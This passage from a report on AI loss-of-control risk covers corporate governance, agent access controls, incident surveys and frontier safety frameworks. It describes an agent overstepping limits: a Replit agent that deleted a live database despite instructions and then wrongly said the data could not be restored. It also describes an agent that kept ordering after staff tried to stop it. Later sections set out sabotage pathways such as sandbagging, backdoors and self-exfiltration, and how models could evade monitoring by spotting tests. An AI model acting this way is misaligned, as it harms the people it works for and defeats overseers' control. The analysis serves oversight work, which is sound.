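The separate assessment of effects on society is the best place to consider loss of control, because it covers harm to people outside the company. But the company decides how thorough to make it. A certificate shows that the retailer has a process for finding and treating risks, but an auditor could certify a company whose process had never recorded loss of control as a risk.

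Stanford HAI's overview of responsible AI links ISO/IEC 42001 to six of 14 topics, including security, safety and accountability. It links neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework to human oversight, even though NIST asks companies to define and document how people will oversee each system. This omission is a good reason not to choose a standard from someone else's summary table.

Both standards also work best when one owner can answer for one system. Elham Tabassi, listed by NIST as its framework's author, now worries about agents that pass their work to one another, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Errors build up along the chain, and the weakest agent determines the whole chain's safety. If the retailer's forecasting agent belongs to the data team and its purchasing agent to operations, each team could pass its own review while nobody examines what the two agents do together.

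### What boards see

Directors decide which risks executives have to report on, though they don't manage individual risks themselves. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) describes two reviews of American companies' shareholder documents that found very different rates of disclosed board oversight of AI. The shareholder adviser ISS found that only 245 of more than 3,000 companies, about 8%, disclosed some oversight. Glass Lewis, a rival adviser, found that 54% of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies, did so.

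Size probably accounts for much of the difference. Even among the S&P 100, 45% disclosed a policy on AI, 28% both a policy and board oversight, and 29% neither. Some of those companies' boards may discuss AI without telling shareholders. Investors are pressing them to say more. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI* (2026) summarises interviews that the accounting firm EY held with investors managing $55 trillion, who want to know which committee is responsible for AI and what management reports to it.

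The description of a risk also matters when a board chooses which committee will oversee it. Morrison reports that audit committees most often oversee AI, although companies have been shifting towards technology committees since 2023. An audit committee mainly deals with accounts and internal controls, so it is likely to ask whether staff followed the AI policy. A technology committee is more likely to ask what the company's agents will be able to do next year, but it may also be keener for the company to adopt them.

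Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports on a survey conducted with the directors' network BoardProspects. Discussing AI less often than at every meeting may be enough for a retailer, but it looks too infrequent for a company that gives its agents new powers every month.

Estimates of how many directors understand AI vary even more. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), an April press release, reports that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Morgan Stanley, using ISS data from June 2026, estimates that about a fifth of non-executive directors have AI skills. Boards cannot have changed that much in six months, so the two must be using different definitions. ISS data also show that 62% of the directors it credits with AI skills joined their board in 2022 or earlier.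 Morgan Stanley infers that few of them held an executive job while a company was adopting AI.

The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice* draws on a survey of 130 executives in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Of these, 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent and 25% said it had little or no fluency. These are employees' opinions of their own directors, whose knowledge nobody tested. The same executives most often named cybersecurity as the leading AI risk (58%), so a board that relies on their briefings will presumably hear a lot about it.

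### The legal duty to monitor

American directors can also face lawsuits for failing to monitor their company. Delaware law applies to most large US companies. Under a 1996 Delaware decision known as *Caremark*, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement.

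Two decisions suggest how this might apply to AI. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety, the company's most important safety risk, and no regular process for discussing it. In 2009, a lower Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The court treated that as misjudging a business risk, which differs from ignoring illegal conduct.

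For an ordinary retailer, loss of control is probably closer to the Citigroup case, since few laws deal with it and AI is not the retailer's main product. A frontier developer is more like Blue Bell. It sells AI models, so a court might well expect its board to have a way of hearing about safety failures. Shareholders would also have a much easier case to bring if Australia made companies report AI safety incidents, because a board that never asked about them would be ignoring a legal obligation.

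The duty has a limited effect on what directors learn. They need a working reporting system, but the law largely lets them decide what the reports cover. A board that receives a thorough quarterly update on phishing and privacy could well satisfy a court without ever hearing that an AI agent had ignored an attempt to stop it.

### Does the description really shape the outcome?

The way staff describe a risk plausibly affects who owns it and what the owner does, but there is little direct evidence. In one case, the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email called the incident a security vulnerability, and it stayed with security technicians for days. Researchers could test the effect properly by giving several hundred risk managers the same incident under different labels, then recording which department they sent it to and what they asked that department to do. This would cost less than most of the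 surveys discussed here.

The closest statistical evidence comes from McKinsey, which scores organisations on four levels of "maturity" in responsible AI. Organisations where AI-specific governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams were accountable for responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function.

A gap of 0.8 is large on a four-level scale, but having an owner may not be the cause. Only 5% of about 500 organisations had no owner, so the lower average comes from roughly 25 organisations. Organisations that spent more on responsible AI also scored higher, and a company with a large budget can more easily afford a dedicated owner. Companies that already take AI risks seriously may also be more likely to create the role.

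There is also some circularity, because two of the five dimensions in McKinsey's model are governance and the governance of AI agents, and clear ownership is part of good governance. If the overall score is a simple average, a company that scored two levels lower on each of those two dimensions and the same on the other three would score 0.8 points lower overall (4 ÷ 5). Having no owner could therefore lower the overall score without affecting the other three dimensions.

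McKinsey's result compares having an owner with having none, so it is a fair argument for naming an owner, but not for choosing one department over another. Testing whether the description matters would require comparing similar companies that gave the same risk to different departments, such as security and legal, to see which department found more of the agents that nobody could switch off.

### Which concerns get through

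An owner also needs other people to act, which can be hard to achieve. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 industry practitioners who work on responsible AI. They found that organisations mostly reacted to outside pressure, accountability was often unclear, and incentives did not reward the work. It was much easier for staff to raise a problem that had reached the newspapers than one that might appear next year.

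*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies that organised work around launch dates. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Those who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

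Both studies predate the widespread use of agents, and their interviewees dealt largely with problems such as bias. People who agree to be interviewed about such work may also be more frustrated than their colleagues. More recent survey respondents were less critical of senior managers. Only 14% of organisations in Stanford HAI's survey named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle to responsible AI, while 59% named gaps in knowledge and training and 48% named limited resources or budgets. Of companies with revenue of $30 billion or more, 41% expected to invest at least $25 million in responsible AI.

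The incentives that Rakova, Ali and their colleagues described would still disadvantage work on loss of control more than work on bias. A biased hiring tool produces rejected applicants who can complain and rejection rates that staff can chart. Loss of control has produced no comparable complaints or figures, and precautions against it can delay a launch. Staff who want attention for it may do better with a smaller question that they can answer with a number. For instance, the engineer who tried to stop the purchasing agent could report how many orders the agent placed after losing its access, and ask for a target of zero.

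## Controlling AI agents in companies that buy AI

The retailer's purchasing agent poses a small, everyday version of the control problem. A chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent can act by itself. McKinsey describes a move from systems "saying the wrong thing" to systems "doing the wrong thing". A company that buys agents has to decide what they may do, find out what they did and be able to stop them. Security and IT staff usually handle this work, under headings such as access management, unapproved tools and unintended actions.

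### How agents get access

An agent needs credentials to act on a company's systems. An employee who wants an agent to reorder stock might create a digital key for it, or let it work through the employee's own account. With the employee's account, the agent can do everything the employee can, including things the task doesn't require. A key usually keeps working after the project ends unless somebody remembers to cancel it.

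Raj Sharma, a managing partner at the accounting firm EY, wrote in Fortune (2026) that most companies can count the people with access to their financial systems, but few can count the AI agents. Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells software for managing such access, surveyed 235 senior security leaders. According to Dataconomy, 71% of their organisations used AI tools that reached core business systems, but only 16% governed that access effectively.

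Employees also adopt many tools without asking the IT department. In a survey of 1,000 IT, data and security decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, commissioned by the data-protection company Veeam, 67% said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track (ITWeb, *AI governance fuels boardroom tension*, 2026). In a March poll by EY (2026), 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through AI tools that employees had used without authorisation.

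Banning AI tools may not help much. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk. The manager says "blocking access doesn't work".

### What companies let agents do

In December, EY (2026) released a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government on trust in AI agents, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

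A survey by Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, seems to contradict this. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*, 95% of organisations did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review. Both results could be right if a person often checks the decisions that agents "make or approve", or if executives consider far fewer decisions "high-stakes" than "material".

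Pogorelec reports on a larger survey, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Pogorelec names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade. For each of five categories of AI, more than half of respondents said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. One category was robotic process automation, which has run unattended for years, so some of this independence is not new.

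Companies don't always follow their AI policies. In September EY (2026) published a poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*), but 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). Among the companies using agents, 49% had not adapted their governance to them.

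Of Vanson Bourne's respondents, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among the highest priorities, and only 26% named deploying AI as fast as possible. Yet 87% said AI projects needed quicker authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective control.

### Why one survey finds 8% and another 80%

Survey estimates of how often companies have AI incidents vary widely. In October IBM (2026) reported that 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East had seen an AI-related incident reach their board or top management in the past year, and that 40% of the affected organisations changed an AI governance policy or framework in response. Stanford HAI, using McKinsey's survey, reported that 8% of organisations had had an AI incident.

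Two more surveys help explain the difference. In June, IBM (2026) published a study of technology chiefs, also conducted with Oxford Economics, that counted agent incidents per organisation. *The State of AI 2026* (Osterman Research, 2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, asked about security incidents involving agents.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
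| McKinsey | About 500 organisations | Answered December 2025 to January 2026 | An AI incident (question wording unpublished) | 8% had one |
| IBM, June | 2,000 technology chiefs | Answered January to April 2026 | An unintended or harmful event involving an agent that required human correction | 54 a year on average |
| EY, September | 202 AI decision-makers at large US companies | Published September 2026 | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% had one |
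| IBM, October | 3,221 executives at employers with at least 1,000 staff | Answered September 2026 | An agent failure, data exposure, decision error or security breach that reached top management | 80% had one |
| Osterman Research | 750 leaders in data, security and AI | Published 2026 | A security incident involving an agent, broadly defined | 88% had one |
| EY, December | 1,754 senior leaders | Published December 2026 | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention | 99% had one |

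The definition of "incident" probably explains most of the difference. IBM's October survey counted everything from a bad AI-driven decision to a security breach. Someone who sees only the word "incident" may think of an event that hurt customers or made the news. EY's two surveys show a similar effect, although different people answered them. The result was 36% when an incident had to do material harm and 99% when a near miss was enough.

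A simple model shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose every company has 54 small agent problems a year, which occur independently, and a respondent considers a fraction *q* of them serious enough to report. The share of companies reporting at least one is then

1 − e^(−54*q*)

This gives 8% if respondents count about one problem in 650, 80% if they count one in 34, and 99% if they count one in 12. These numbers are rough, because real companies differ greatly in how many agents they run. But executives with identical experiences could produce results as far apart as 8% and 80% if they used different thresholds for which problems to count.

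The surveys also had different respondents. IBM's October respondents all worked for employers with at least 1,000 staff, and big organisations have more systems that can fail. McKinsey's respondents specialised in AI governance, risk or investment, so they should have been more likely to know about incidents, which makes the 8% harder to explain.

Timing may also account for some of the gap, because the use of agents grew during 2026, but it cannot account for most of it. Only 35% of IBM's October respondents ran agents in production. Even if all of them were among the 80% that reported an incident, at least 45% of respondents reported one without running agents in production. Some of these may have had trouble with agents on trial, but others must have been reporting leaks or mistakes involving other kinds of AI.

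In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, Nordqvist (2026) warns against reading the 80% as an incident rate for all businesses. Nordqvist also notes that companies may have retrained staff or fixed the software without changing policy, so the 60% that reported no policy change did not necessarily ignore the problem.

IBM's June study gives the best idea of severity. About 17% of agent incidents took more than four hours to contain, which works out at roughly nine a year for the average organisation. Of these, 37% led to data exposure or a security breach and 33% caused failures that spread from one system to another. These are serious business problems, but people contained them. SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* lists "loss of control" among the security incidents in the AvePoint survey, but presumably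 means something much milder than a lasting loss of control. None of these surveys gives a rate for unrecoverable incidents.

### The usual measures

Most advice on controlling agents includes some version of the same seven measures: an inventory, a named owner, limited permissions, human approval, logs, an off switch and incident reviews. Few companies seem to have them all. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders and found that 21% had a mature governance model for agents. According to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents While Governance Struggles*, the others lacked safeguards such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, live monitoring and audit trails.

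An inventory records each agent, its purpose, the systems it can reach and the credentials it uses. The other measures depend on it, because nobody can restrict or switch off an agent they don't know about. If the retailer's inventory had included credentials, an engineer could have found the purchasing agent's second set before an emergency. But an inventory based on asking managers will miss agents that employees set up without telling them, so IT staff also have to check which keys are in use and which AI suppliers the company pays. In EY's September poll, 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems.

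A named owner can stop an agent immediately, without calling a meeting. Companies have assigned this responsibility more clearly at the top than lower down. In IBM's October survey, 98% of respondents had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When IBM asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. An owner also needs authority over the system, but two-thirds of the technology chiefs in IBM's June study said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

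Limiting an agent's permissions is probably the most valuable measure, because it works whatever the cause of the failure. If the payment system refuses orders above $5,000, the purchasing agent cannot place one for $50,000, whether it misread a field, learned the wrong goal or followed an attacker's instructions. But limits cannot prevent harm from actions they allow, and permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records.

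Human approval can stop a mistake before it takes effect, but it uses up people's time. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 400 orders a day. A buyer who spends 30 seconds on each will need 3 hours and 20 minutes, and by the end will probably be clicking "approve" without reading. If the retailer requires approval only for orders above $5,000, the buyer might have just ten to check and can check them properly, but the agent could then place three orders of $4,000 without approval. Approval also depends on the buyer having accurate information, which is a problem if the agent writes the summary the buyer reads.

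Logs let staff reconstruct what an agent did and spot patterns that no single action would reveal. They help prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed. In EY's December survey, 52% of organisations had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. The most reliable logs come from the systems the agent uses, because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong.

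An off switch limits how long a failure lasts. In the same EY survey, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Many of them may never have tried, since Grant Thornton found that only one in five organisations had tested a response plan for AI failures. To test its off switch properly, the retailer would need to revoke every credential, cancel scheduled tasks, stop any agents that the first one had started, and then watch the suppliers' systems for new orders. It would also need to act quickly, because an agent that places an order every two minutes will place 120 in the four hours that IBM uses as its threshold for a severe incident.

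Companies review incidents to prevent similar failures. They can also review near misses, such as the engineer's failed attempt to stop the purchasing agent. But a company that buys AI can seldom trace a failure back to how the supplier trained the model. Few companies monitor their suppliers closely. Among respondents to IBM's October survey, 21% continuously monitored AI risk from third parties, and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

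### Do the measures work?

EY's December survey offers some evidence that controls on AI agents help. Only 6% of organisations had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with these controls had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. However, the 6% is only about 105 organisations, they judged their own success, and EY sells advice on such controls.

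Among organisations with the controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. This extra trust may be a sensible use of better protection, but it can cancel out the benefit. If a company halves the share of mistakes that take effect but lets its agents act twice as often, it ends up with as much damage as before.

According to IBM's June figures, organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents and ran 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance. If both comparisons involve the same two groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about 5% as many incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16). Better controls may explain part of that difference. But a company with 16 times as many agents probably uses many of them for small, safe tasks, and may notice a smaller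 share of their mistakes.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a customer's live database after being told to make no further changes without permission. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and described the experience in public posts. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

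The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. Under the definitions in this report, the incident was an unintended action from which the user recovered quickly. The harm would have been greater if Lemkin had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced changes. Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on new code could not reach live data by default. It also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Both changes limit what the agent can do, rather than relying on an instruction it could disregard.

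The supplier made these changes, which protected all its customers. Lemkin could have kept separate backups or refused the agent access to live data, but could not have redesigned the product. Deployers who attract less public attention may find it harder to get a supplier to act so quickly.

### Does governing agents reduce the larger risk?

Companies that deploy AI decide much of the access that a system would need to cause a loss of control. A model that started to fail at thousands of companies at once would do less total harm if most of them had limited its permissions and could cut it off within minutes.

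Governing agents also helps prepare companies for a larger emergency, because staff who have practised stopping an agent know which keys to revoke and whom to call. If companies recorded how often an agent carried on after someone tried to stop it, and shared the results, researchers would have some of the data on near misses that they now lack. Customer demand also gives suppliers a commercial reason to build reliable controls. In IBM's October survey, 29% of executives expected that by 2027 they would need to be able to halt all agents across the organisation immediately.

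One objection to these measures is that they assume people can always stop the system. They are designed mainly to handle agents' mistakes and attacks by outsiders. A capable system working against its overseers might describe a harmful action as routine, or obtain credentials that aren't in any inventory. It might also behave well in a shutdown drill but not in an emergency. Leading models already often recognise when they are being tested, so as models improve, a successful drill will become weaker evidence that people can stop the system.

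Deployers' controls also don't cover what happens inside an AI developer. OpenAI was running the Medicare agent itself, so no customer's approval rule or spending limit applied to it.

Good controls could contribute to the passive form of loss of control by making companies comfortable handing over more work. If the retailer's agents did all its purchasing for three years and the human buyers left, managers could still switch the agents off, but doing so would empty the shelves within a week. Managers would therefore hesitate to do it even when they had good reason to.

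This work probably reduces the larger risk, but only modestly, and mostly through measures that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. A payment system that enforces a spending limit would restrain a misaligned agent as well as a confused one, unless the agent could break into the payment system, while a written instruction not to overspend might restrain neither. A deployer can do very little against an agent that could defeat good security, so protection would depend on the developer's decisions about whether to train and release it.

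A deployer can make its existing measures more effective at little cost. It can run shutdown tests without warning, block the agent's access at the systems it uses instead of sending the agent a command to stop, and ask a colleague to look for ways around the controls. The retailer could also have its staff do a day's purchasing by hand every few months, so that switching off the agents remains a realistic option.

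## Setting danger thresholds in companies that build frontier AI

The largest developers have published frontier safety frameworks that describe how they will decide whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The frameworks set a threshold for each dangerous ability, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, hold the model back or explain why it is safe to continue. This avoids one problem with risk matrices, because the developer only has to estimate whether the model could help terrorists, not how often they will ask.

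### Seven frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was the company's fifth version since February. The table compares it with frameworks that six other developers published in 2025. Some of those developers may have revised their frameworks since.

| Developer and version | Misuse risks | Risks nearest to loss of control | What a threshold requires |
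|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Safeguards, and a risk report that justifies going on |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves AI | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | Internal review of a safety case before release |
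| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None | "High": no release. "Critical": stop development |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks | Advanced autonomy | Reduce the risk before deployment, or pause |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks | Automated AI research | No release without adequate safeguards |
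| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control | Test scores within set limits before release |

All seven developers name chemical and biological weapons, and all except Anthropic name cyberattacks. They agree much less about loss of control. Several list automated AI research, which could lead to loss of control by speeding up progress until people can't keep up with it. Anthropic warns that this research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly.

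OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds for three "tracked" categories of risk, but not for a longer list of "research" categories. The research list included a model's ability to undermine safeguards, hide what it can do during tests or copy itself to other machines. A system would need these abilities for an active loss of control. To become a tracked category, a risk had to be measurable, among other criteria.

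### Who can waive a threshold

The developer's own executives usually make the final decision, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy gives an outside evaluator a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and any training or deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, executives decide and a board committee oversees them.

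According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its commitments by splitting the policy into what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

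The argument has some force, but every developer can use it. Similarly, each of the 10,000 retailers in the section on ranking could call its share of a catastrophe too small to discuss. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each has a much larger share of the risk and more influence on the others.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such a case and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for changing the policy. In such a race, the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.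 Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a similar exception. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, provided that it said so publicly.

A developer can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy that takes effect on the day it is published, although the company has to record what changed. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. It had concluded that the level of ability it first chose was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. That may well have been correct, but a company whose models are close to a threshold has an obvious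 interest in finding it too strict, so it helps if outsiders can examine the reasons.

### Why misuse thresholds are more concrete

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A developer can test this fairly directly by recruiting science graduates, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and asking weapons experts to grade the plans. People may disagree about what "significantly" means, but the type of attacker and the skills they lack are known.

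The threshold for misalignment is much vaguer. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. A system reaches the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Testers need to find out how the model would behave if it believed nobody was checking, which is difficult because they have no attacker to imitate and leading models often recognise a test.

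Experts on loss of control are also harder to find than experts on dangerous pathogens, which biologists have studied for well over a century. Nobody has long experience of AI systems that sabotage their developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model scores well because it behaves well or because its training taught it to do well on the test.

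A precise threshold can still be a poor measure of danger. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit of less than 50% on how often its models could lie in a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can check whether a model meets that limit, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The test also measures lying in short exchanges, which is only indirect evidence of whether people could stop a capable agent.

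Misuse thresholds can be vague too. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, few of whom are likely to be available for a trial. Still, developers have had more practice with misuse. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with serious misuse by people.

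### Measuring automated research

Anthropic has tried to make its threshold for automated AI research more exact. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also reaches the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as its previous rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely.

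"Twice as fast" needs some explaining, because AI progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the improvement would have to be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If *g* is the normal yearly improvement and *G* the one observed, the speed-up is

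log *G* ÷ log *g*

A 27-fold improvement would count as a speed-up of 1.5 (log 27 ÷ log 9), which is below the threshold.

The July revision settled how to treat a case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose the yearly improvement would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been (log 9 ÷ log 3 = 2). Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and the observed pace would not have changed. The drawback is that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without the measure showing it.

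Even a carefully defined threshold leaves a lot to judgement. In February, before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that the assessments needed to do so were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to reach the threshold.

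### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. Each has to describe the threats, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place, and to explain why the benefits of continuing justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the new policy. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and rated four threats:

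| Threat | Main reasons given | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | No sign of dangerous, consistent goals; too little skill at deception to invalidate the evidence | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | The model is far from automating the work | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Filters, vetting of users and protection against theft | Very low but not negligible |
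| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model could not yet help a well-resourced team | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

A form of misuse received the highest rating. Anthropic's case on sabotage rested largely on what the model was like, while its case on known weapons rested more on safeguards around the model. A developer can strengthen a filter quickly, but it might have to retrain the model if it had misjudged the model's goals.

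Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The model might pursue dangerous goals persistently or only in some situations, or it might make a mistake where the stakes are very high. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from a hypothetical 2% to 3%. Because the added risk would be at least half as large as the original risk, Anthropic ranks sabotage close to the catastrophes it could lead to.

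The report considers eight pathways to harm:

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do slightly worse work across much of the company's safety research |
| Targeted sabotage | Spoil particular pieces of safety research |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses in software that a later misaligned model could use |
| Poisoned training data | Pass bad behaviour on to later models |
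| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside machines and operate there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without oversight |
| Sabotage at other developers | Interfere with research at other companies that use it |
| Sabotage in governments | Distort important official decisions |

Self-exfiltration and rogue deployment come closest to the strict definition of loss of control. Most of the other pathways would cause harm later, for example by giving researchers too favourable a view of the next model. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is especially hard to detect because poor work also has many innocent causes.

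The eight pathways also show how much the risk depends on where people use a model. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if people closely reviewed a model's work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic already used Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data, sometimes without a human operator. A developer therefore faces much of this risk before it releases a model.

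### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of 15 July, in particular Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It replaces "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raises the rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The argument consists of eight claims, which amount roughly to this:

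1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's checks intentionally.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic has already found is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations is more plausible, but the expected harm from it is low.
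5. If known or situational misalignment did start to cause serious harm, people would probably stop it before it became catastrophic.
6. People would be "somewhat likely" to stop a catastrophe caused by general misalignment that they had not noticed.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

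Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it. This is reassuring only if the models are bad at hiding it, because models that were good at hiding it would probably pass the tests whether or not they were misaligned.

The fifth claim relies partly on a model having to misbehave several times before it caused a catastrophe. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching any one attempt, the chance that it misses ten in a row is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So even weak monitoring can work well against repeated misbehaviour, provided each attempt has an independent chance of detection. A model that could tell when nobody was watching might make all ten attempts at those times, and the monitoring would catch none.

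Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes or recognise tests more often, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. The company also asked Claude to review the assessment. That may have caught some errors, but a model's opinion is weak evidence of whether that model can be trusted.

### What METR concluded

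METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

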